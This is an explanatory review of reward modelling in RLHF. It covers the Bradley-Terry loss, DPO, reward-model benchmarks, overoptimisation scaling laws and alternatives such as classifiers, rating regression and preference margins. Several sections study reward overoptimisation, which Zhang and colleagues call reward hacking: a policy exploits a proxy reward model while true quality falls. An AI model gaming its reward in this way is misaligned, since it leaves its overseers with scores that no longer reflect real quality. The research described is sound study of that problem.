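# Alternatives to the Bradley-Terry reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback

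## What does a standard reward model learn, and how is it judged?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that score highly. ChatGPT made the technique widely known, and it is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of question and answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

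Developers start from a model that already follows instructions. They sample two answers from it for each of many prompts, labellers mark the one they prefer, and the developers fit a reward model to these preference pairs. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then samples new answers from the model being trained (the policy), scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's probability distribution over answers moves away from the starting model's. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a changing policy produces answers further and further from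 the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### From choices to scores

The formula that links choices to scores comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. Every item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B on prompt $x$ becomes

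$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, with $y_w$ the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ the other, the loss is the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

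Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a 2 and the rejected one a 1. The gap is 1, the preference probability is $\sigma(1)=0.731$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.313. Widening the gap to 3 would lower the loss to 0.049. A wider gap always lowers the loss, but the gradient with respect to the gap shrinks quickly, from 0.269 in magnitude at a gap of 1 to 0.047 at a gap of 3.

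Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7 and 6, but the difference is still 1, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Because labellers compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt. They show that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and, under a KL penalty, the same best policy.

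The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 2 for a poem and 1 for a bug fix is no evidence that the poem is better of its kind. Policy training can tolerate this because it only has to choose among answers to one prompt. Filtering a dataset with a single score threshold is less reliable, since each prompt's scores can be offset by an amount that the loss doesn't constrain. These offsets may well be small in practice because the network shares its weights across prompts, but the training objective doesn't ensure this. The usual fix is to recentre the scores, for example by subtracting the average score of the starting model's answers. The loss does constrain the scale of the scores, since doubling a difference of 1 between two answers would raise the predicted probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred from 0.731 to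 0.881. However, some researchers argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, which means ranking answers as the true reward does, on any scale.

### The network, and what it takes for granted

To build the usual reward model, called a scalar reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the output layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a linear layer that has a single output. The network reads the prompt and answer together, and the new layer converts the hidden state at the last token (a vector of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) into one number. Liu and colleagues observe that if the rest of the network stayed frozen, fitting the new layer would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. In practice, developers train all the weights. Most of the alternatives are claimed to outperform this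 baseline.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one latent score, so when two labellers disagree about an answer because they want different things, the model treats their disagreement as noise around a common value. Using a single score also forces preferences to be transitive, in a rather strong form. If labellers prefer A to B with probability 0.731 and B to C with probability 0.731, each score gap is 1, so the model must predict that they prefer A to C with probability $\sigma(2)=0.881$. It cannot represent cyclic preferences, where labellers usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

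The label is also binary. Some annotation interfaces record how strongly a labeller prefers an answer, but the standard loss uses only which answer won. The score also has no error bar. The 0.731 describes how divided labellers would be if the scores were right, not how likely the scores are to be wrong. A score of 2 looks the same whether the training data contained many similar answers or none.

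A standard reward model scores only finished answers, so during reinforcement learning every token before the last earns a reward of zero. Pan and colleagues trace the credit assignment problem to this sparse signal, because the algorithm has to work out which of perhaps several hundred tokens deserved the reward.

### The best policy for a given reward

Write $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model. Policy training maximises

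$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big).$$

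Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective for each prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

The best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by $\beta$, then normalizes by $Z(x)$. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with scores of 2 and 1, the best policy at $\beta=1$ gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Halving $\beta$ changes these to 0.881 and 0.119. But if the starting model gave the better answer a probability of only 1%, the best policy at $\beta=1$ still produces it less than 3% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, which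 cancels when we divide by $Z(x)$.

Rafailov and colleagues solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference between two rewards. This leaves a preference probability in terms of two language models, with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this probability to fit the policy directly to preference pairs, and so still makes the Bradley-Terry assumptions. Under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent reward functions contains one of this log-ratio form, so the rewriting loses no generality.

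A language model trained this way is also an implicit reward model, because the log ratio of its probability for a response to the reference model's serves as a score for that response. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists implicit reward models alongside discriminative ones, which include the scalar model, and generative ones, in which a language model gives its verdict as text or as the probability of a verdict word.

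### Tests on fixed answers

The easiest way to test a reward model is to measure its pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would score 50%. For some years researchers measured accuracy on pairs held out from human preference datasets. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on those datasets at between 60 and 70%, because labellers often disagree about which answer is better, and this leaves little room for a new method to show an improvement.

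RewardBench was an attempt to get round this with pairs that have a checkable reason for the label. It holds 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer:

- Chat (358 prompts) pairs clearly good answers with clearly worse ones.
- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and answers that look polished but respond to a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) tests for refusal of dangerous requests and also for needless refusal of harmless ones.
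- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code against code with a bug, and reference solutions to mathematics problems against wrong ones.

The original leaderboard score also included the older human preference sets, at half weight. In 2024 the best model scored 89.0 overall, and the top models already scored above 96 on Chat.

Results on that leaderboard are also hard to interpret. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models generalised badly to the older preference sets. A 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model scored 52.8 there, while leading scalar models scored between 71 and 75. But these public models were built from different starting models and different preference data, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the gap is due to the DPO models' implicit rewards.

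*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench from an overlapping team, contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on the question) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, which lowers the risk that they appeared in a reward model's training data. Outside the ties domain, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

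Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. Some of that drop would follow from the change from pairs to a choice among four answers. A reward model that put the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would score 90% on pairs and about 73% on sets of four. Some domains are also small. Precise instruction following counts for a sixth of the total but has only 160 prompts, so a score near 50% there has a standard error of about four points. Malik and colleagues also report that training for more than one pass over the data can help, although training customarily stops after one. A new method that beats a scalar model trained for one pass may therefore be beating an undertrained baseline.

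Three other test sets recur in this literature. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, RM-Bench measures sensitivity to subtle changes in content and robustness to style bias. JudgeBench, designed for language models acting as judges, has pairs of answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labelled by objective correctness. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is by far the largest, with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 answers. One part measures agreement with human preferences on prompts that people wrote, and the other measures whether a reward model can pick correct answers out of a larger set. The PPE paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), also compares benchmark scores with the results of policy training. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy predicts those results.

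Best-of-N sampling is closer to real use. It samples N answers from a fixed policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It needs no training, and only the order of the scores matters. The standard formula for its divergence from the fixed policy is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which gives 1.8 for N = 16 and about 10 for N = 60,000. The most direct test is to train a policy with the reward model and judge its answers, but this takes a lot of compute, and the outcome depends on much besides the reward model. Pan and colleagues list the choice of algorithm, the curation of data, the quality of value estimation and the sampling procedure as confounders.

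### When the score rises and quality falls

Tests on a fixed set of answers miss a failure that appears only under optimisation. A policy trained against a reward model for long enough learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. The learned reward then keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Measuring this with people is expensive because it requires new human labels at many points during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a way to avoid this expense that others have since reused.

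They let a large reward model stand in for the human. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher. The experimenters trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-N or by PPO, and tracked the gold score, which the optimiser never used. The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted well:

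$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

(This $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero, the starting policy's score, at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form on data up to N = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. In their runs, the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

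Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extrapolation, because well-behaved independent noise in the proxy would not explain it. With only that kind of noise, selecting on the proxy would be less efficient, but the expected gold score would still rise. An example of extrapolation is that longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps.

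The judge in this experiment was built to give every answer a single score, so its preferences were always transitive, yet overoptimisation still appeared. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without circular preferences or disagreement among labellers, and an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model that handles both does not necessarily prevent it. The experiment also cannot measure the gap between what labellers choose and what they really want, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

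Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive and test a law in which the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The predicted dependence on data fits closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy on noiseless labels. Plain $\log M$ reaches 0.990 there, and the statistical test does not distinguish them, but it favours the square root for the larger proxies. They optimised using best-of-N and by reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy, and none of the labels came from people.

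If the law holds more widely, the safe distance from the starting policy grows with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. Two reward models trained on different amounts of data would then reach their peaks at different distances, so comparing them at one fixed distance could favour either for reasons unrelated to its loss function or architecture.

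## Must a reward model be trained to predict preference probabilities?

The Bradley-Terry loss trains a reward model to predict how often labellers will prefer one answer to another, but best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue from this that a reward model needs only order consistency. For any two answers, the learned scores $\hat r$ should differ in the same direction as the true rewards $r$:

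$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0.$$

A model with this property is a strictly increasing function of the true reward. Bradley-Terry training is one way to get such a model, but on this view any other objective that produces the correct order would work equally well.

For best-of-N, a reward model only needs to put the answers in the right order. In policy training under a KL penalty, the spacing of the scores also matters, because the best policy weights each answer by the exponential of its reward. For example, if three answers start out equally likely and have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best policy at $\beta=1$ gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and its average true reward is 1.58. A reward model that scores them 2, 1.9 and 0 has the order right, but the best policy for those scores produces the middle answer 44% of the time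 and averages only 1.42. Sun and colleagues claim that order is enough for sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits (problems in which a system picks one action per situation and collects its reward), and their experiments all use best-of-N.

Nobody observes the true order, only labels that are sometimes wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that a labeller is right more often than not, especially when the gap in true reward is wide. Under this assumption, the true order is the one that agrees with the most labels, so it makes sense to train the reward model to agree with the labels.

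Their formal guarantee is much weaker than this intuition. If the model disagrees with the labels on at most a fraction $\delta\epsilon$ of pairs, it orders at least $1-4\epsilon-\delta-\kappa$ of them correctly, where $\kappa$ is the share of pairs on which labellers are less reliable than required. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.02$, the guarantee is 90% minus $\kappa$, but the model can disagree with at most 4 labels in 10,000, and the required reliability is about 99%. The guarantee gives no useful bound on human preference datasets, where accuracy peaks between 60 and 70%.

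### Why Bradley-Terry works with so few comparisons

Sun and colleagues devote part of their paper to defending the use of the Bradley-Terry model in reward modelling, where there seem to be too few comparisons to fit it. The model was designed for tournaments in which every player plays many matches, and the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena still uses it that way, with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. That gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers, while estimating $N$ separate strengths takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons.

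A reward model learns one function from an answer's embedding (the vector by which a language model represents it) to a score, rather than a separate strength for each answer, so a comparison between two answers also provides information about similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones over most of the embedding space, and differences in score approach differences in true reward. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, that few comparisons have a near-certain outcome, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss with a network of suitable size.

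The rate is less reassuring. With $n$ comparisons and $d$ numbers in the embedding, the main factor in the error bound shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s+d}},$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness of the reward and $\alpha$ how rare near-certain outcomes are. Put in $s=2$, $\alpha=1$ and the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA 7B, and a thousand times more data lowers this factor by less than 1%. The bound covers the worst case, and real rewards probably depend on far fewer directions than that. Still, the theorem is better read as a proof that Bradley-Terry training converges eventually than as an explanation of why it works with tens of thousands of comparisons.

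### A classifier for winners and losers

The alternative that Sun and colleagues propose is very simple. Split each preference pair into two separate examples, label one answer "winner" and the other "loser", and train an ordinary binary classifier to tell them apart without showing it the rival. The classifier's raw output $f$, before the logistic function turns it into a probability, serves as the reward. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a pair contributes

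$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}}=-\log\sigma\big(f(x,y_w)\big)-\log\big(1-\sigma(f(x,y_l))\big).$$

If the classifier correctly classifies both the winner and the loser, it has put them in the right order. An ordering error therefore requires at least one misclassified answer, so the rate of ordering errors is at most the sum of the error rates on winners and on losers. A classifier that misclassifies 10% of winners and 10% of losers gets at most 20% of pairs wrong. The actual rate may be much lower, because the classifier can label both answers as winners and still give the real winner the higher score.

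Shifting both scores by the same amount changes the classification loss but not the Bradley-Terry loss. If the winner scores 2 and the loser scores 1, the classification loss is 1.440 and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313. Lowering both scores by 1.5 reduces the classification loss to 0.948 and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. So the classifier has to learn where zero lies, while Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the zero point for any prompt.

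It also still predicts a probability, but a different one: the chance that an answer beats a rival, averaged over the rivals it might have been compared with. If the pool of rivals is fixed, this chance rises with the answer's true reward, so in principle it ranks answers correctly. But when labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own pool, and a mediocre answer will usually win if most models answer that prompt badly.

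Sun and colleagues compared the losses in more than 12,000 runs. Six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations) answered prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. Open-source gold reward models stood in for the labellers and made more mistakes on close pairs. The researchers tested six label error rates between 5% and 38%, used between 5,000 and 40,000 labelled pairs, tried three ways of choosing which answers to pair, and repeated the runs with five random seeds. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 answers to every test prompt, and the researchers measured how much the gold score improved over the base model's.

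The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model with 40,000 pairs and the default noise level. They also did better at every dataset size tested, and their performance fell less as label noise increased. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues show the size of the classifiers' advantage only in charts of gold reward and don't report an average margin.

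One version of the classifier used the same small neural network as the Bradley-Terry model, with the same settings and data, so that comparison isolates the effect of the loss function. A second version used LightGBM, a decision-tree method, which changes the model as well. The simulated labellers chose the better answer with a probability equal to the logistic function of the scaled reward gap. This is exactly what the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so a violated assumption cannot explain why it did worse. The likely reason is that the classifier's estimates suffer less from noise.

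It is unclear whether this carries over to reward models in normal use. The models tested were three-layer networks or decision trees on top of fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B, small enough to train in under half an hour on one processor core. Training a reward model usually updates all the weights, so the loss changes the embeddings too.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Neither objective requires the two answers to respond to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues show that comparing across prompts can produce more accurate labels if the rewards of the answers to each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same general shape. Answers to different prompts then tend to differ more in reward, and labellers make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In their Gaussian example, doubling the spread of rewards raises the share of pairs labelled correctly from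 67.5% to 77.8%.

In the experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt pairs. To find out why, Sun and colleagues built two artificial datasets from ten scored answers per prompt, one pairing the two middle-ranked answers and the other pairing the best with the worst. On the similar pairs, same-prompt training often produced a nearly useless reward model. Cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal there but made little difference on the contrasting pairs. Randomly drawn pairs, the kind developers normally label, had reward gaps close to those of the similar pairs.

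The labeller in these experiments was a gold reward model that scores any answer to any prompt on one scale, so it can easily compare the quality of a poem with the quality of a bug fix. People might find that comparison baffling, and Sun and colleagues did not ask any to make it. Such comparisons are also in some tension with their convergence result, which favours comparing answers that are fairly close in reward, because the estimated gap becomes unstable when the outcome is nearly certain.

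### Regression on ratings

Labellers can also rate each answer by itself, say from 0 for unhelpful to 4 for perfectly helpful. Rating regression trains a reward model to predict this rating by minimising the squared error, $(\hat r(x,y)-\text{rating})^2$. The model's scores have a fixed meaning, so a developer can discard every training example it scores below 3, which is risky with Bradley-Terry scores. However, five levels are coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 even when everyone would prefer the same one.

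For a long time nobody could compare rating regression fairly with Bradley-Terry training, because public datasets seldom had both ratings and preferences of good quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides both. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then stated which answer they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between strength of preference and difference in helpfulness. But in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators consistently preferred one answer.

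Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which annotators conflicted or had no clear preference, which left 6,766 for training, and trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and regression on all five attributes scored 92.4. The standard Bradley-Terry loss reached 91.5. They then tried a new scaled loss, which multiplies the standard one by the strength of the preference, with $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 3:

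$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Scaling the loss has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The scaled loss scored 92.7, almost the same as regression.

At these accuracies, sampling error on RewardBench is about half a point, so the 0.3-point gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is weak evidence of a real difference. The 1.2-point gain from scaling is more informative. Standard Bradley-Terry training discards the strength of the preference, whereas a rating retains much of that information. Most of the gap between regression and Bradley-Terry disappeared once both could use preference strength. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the choice of loss matters less than whether it uses everything the annotators recorded.

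Their best results came from training a reward model on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences with the scaled loss. This model scored 93.7, and extrapolating its weights beyond that point raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024. The combined model was trained on both sets of labels, so the improvement over 93.0 may come as much from the extra labels as from the extra loss.

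The labels were also unusually clean, because filtering had raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). Sun and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry performed best under conditions close to these, so a test on the discarded pairs might have come out differently.

### Training on both at once

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the objectives in a single training run. One language model reads the prompt and answer and produces a feature vector. One linear layer turns this vector into a single score and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. A second linear layer turns the same vector into a rating for each of several attributes and is trained by squared error. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, and the two datasets needn't have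 any prompts in common. A developer can use the preference score, the average attribute rating or a mean of the two as the reward.

Combining the preference and attribute-rating objectives is meant to let each make up for a weakness in the other. Large preference datasets are easy to obtain, but a policy can exploit superficial features that the preferred answers share. Attribute ratings are harder to exploit because an answer has to do well on several at once, but good human ratings are scarce.

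The theoretical link between the two losses starts from the slope of the logistic function, which is never more than 1/4, so if the predicted gap between two scores is off by 0.4, the predicted preference probability is off by at most 0.1. Accurate scores therefore guarantee accurate preference probabilities, but the converse is false, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if preferences and attribute ratings are positively correlated, an answer's average attribute rating is at least $c\,r_s-\varepsilon$, where $r_s$ is its preference score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. A high preference score thus implies some minimum quality on the attributes.

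How much this explains depends on $\varepsilon$, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is small. The proof also treats the feature vector as given, so it does not show why training the two layers together would produce better features. A second theorem addresses this by showing that joint training lowers the error of both outputs. It rests on the argument that every additional related label carries information about the shared weights. That is true, but it supports using more data rather than combining these two losses in particular.

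The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues tested for overoptimisation, which they call reward hacking, on prompts from Unified-Feedback, a different dataset from the one used to train the reward models. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on Skywork80K, a set of 80,000 preference pairs. They took attribute ratings from HelpSteer2, but only for answers already in the preference data, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra text. They then optimised a Gemma 2B policy on the Unified-Feedback prompts by PPO and by best-of-N, with N up to 405, and judged the answers with a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on Unified-Feedback.

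Two earlier remedies for reward hacking each failed one of the tests. ODIN, which has separate outputs for quality and length, had a falling gold score during PPO. GRM, which adds a text-generation objective to reward model training, did well under PPO, but its gold score fell as N grew in best-of-N sampling. The joint model's gold score rose in both tests, and adding the attribute ratings to the reward made little difference compared with using the preference score alone. This suggests that training on the ratings had improved the shared features, since the preference score doesn't use the ratings directly.

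To separate the effect of sharing from that of extra information, Zhang and colleagues also trained a preference model and an attribute model separately on the same labels and averaged their scores. In the best-of-N test, this pair did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model, while the joint model did better. When they repeated the test with larger reward models based on Mistral 7B, neither the plain Bradley-Terry model nor GRM showed clear signs of the hacking that the joint model is meant to fix, although the joint model still had the highest gold scores.

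A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the loss even better. Zhang and colleagues took attribute ratings, derived preference labels from them, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both. The derived preferences contain no new information, yet adding the Bradley-Terry loss raised the attribute output's RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 ratings and from 50.0 to 56.3 with ratings by GPT models. None of these scores is far above chance.

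Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that a 7-billion-parameter joint model beats a 70-billion-parameter model trained on ratings, by 89.0 to 88.8 on RewardBench. The comparison is weak because the difference is well within sampling error and the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 preference pairs that the larger one was not. The larger model was also already out of date, because Wang and colleagues had scored 92.4 with the same kind of five-attribute regression on HelpSteer2, using the newer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

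### When does comparing answers help?

Many datasets begin as numerical ratings from people or another model, which developers then convert into pairs. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask when this is worth doing and compare two ways of learning from the same ratings. The pointwise method fits each rating, while the pairwise method fits the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same prompt. Both methods use squared error.

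In their model, an answer's expected rating is the sum of a part that the reward model can learn and an arbitrary offset that depends only on the prompt, for example because raters are generous on some topics. The offset doesn't affect which answer is best, but the pointwise method has to fit it anyway. In the pairwise method it cancels. If the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features and there are $N$ rated answers, the error bounds are roughly

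$$\text{pointwise: } \varepsilon+\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}, \qquad \text{pairwise: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and some further pointwise terms that vanish when the offsets do. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the ratings, $R$ their largest size, and $d_C$ the number of feature directions that vary among answers to one prompt.

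The term $\varepsilon$ is the part of the ratings that the reward model cannot represent. It doesn't shrink with more data, so the pairwise method does better when the offsets are large. The disadvantage of pairing is in $\alpha_C$, which is large when answers to the same prompt seldom differ in the features that matter. For example, if one answer in a hundred has some valuable property, two random answers to a prompt will differ in it only about 2% of the time, and the other 98% of comparisons give no information about it. The pointwise method can do better when the offsets are small and informative pairs are rare.

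Lee and colleagues checked this on simulated data. As they increased the offsets, the pairwise method went from doing worse than the pointwise method to doing better. They also fitted linear reward models to fixed representations of answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using ratings from existing reward models. With 64 or more rated answers per prompt, the pairwise method picked better answers for all three rating models. With 512, it reduced the shortfall from the best available answer by 9.7% to 24.0%. Few preference datasets have close to that many answers per prompt.

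The theory covers squared errors on ratings, and Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry loss to future work, so earlier results can test the theory only by analogy. The theory would lead us to expect the near-tie in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, because each prompt had only two answers and the rating scale had written definitions that should have limited the offsets. A 70-billion-parameter network that reads the prompt can also probably learn most of the remaining offsets. The derived-preference experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, since it added a pairwise loss to the same ratings. The pairwise loss helped in that experiment, which used a small model that may well have struggled to fit the offsets.

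The classifier is harder to explain. As a pointwise method, it has to learn how good the usual answer to each prompt is, which the Bradley-Terry loss cancels out. By the same logic, the classifier should do relatively well when noise causes most of the error and lose its advantage as the labels improve. Sun and colleagues did find that Bradley-Terry performed better once fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. But more data should also have favoured Bradley-Terry, and the classifier kept its lead up to 40,000 pairs. Either 40,000 noisy pairs are still too few for Bradley-Terry to overtake it, or the analogy between the two settings doesn't hold.

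The theory fits the experiments better when the answers are similar. Pairing two answers to a prompt yields little information when they hardly differ, and Sun and colleagues found same-prompt comparisons close to useless in that case. Their remedy is to compare answers to different prompts, but this has a drawback in Lee and colleagues' model. An offset cancels only between answers to the same prompt, so human labellers who are more generous on some topics than others would bring that bias into every cross-prompt comparison.

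## What is gained by recording how strongly one answer is preferred?

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of language models, describes asking annotators to pick the better of two answers and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, a level that also covered "unsure". Lambert notes that most developers still reduce such labels to "chosen" and "rejected", and that no use of preference strength has become standard.

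Suppose answer A scores 3 points higher than answer B in one pair and only 0.2 higher in another. According to the Bradley-Terry model, labellers prefer A 95% of the time in the first pair and 55% of the time in the second. Developers normally collect one vote per pair, and if A wins both votes, the standard loss treats the two examples identically. A label recording the strength of preference would probably have distinguished them. The reward model can still learn the difference from binary votes by pooling many similar pairs, so strength labels should mainly reduce the amount of data needed.

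When two answers are close in quality, a label recording which one the annotator preferred carries very little information. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set, but on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. Annotators also agreed less with each other on similar answers. Binary training keeps the near-random preference and discards the more useful fact that the answers are nearly equal. A binary dataset has no label for a tie, so developers have to drop tied pairs or force a choice.

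### Margins and soft labels

Llama 2's developers put the strength back by subtracting a margin $m$ from the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

The margin is larger for stronger preferences, for example 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four levels. At a gap of 1, a margin of 3 raises the loss on a "significantly better" pair from 0.313 to 2.127, and the gap has to reach 4 before the loss falls back to 0.313. Meta found that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart. UltraRM, another reward model, also used a margin, according to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025).

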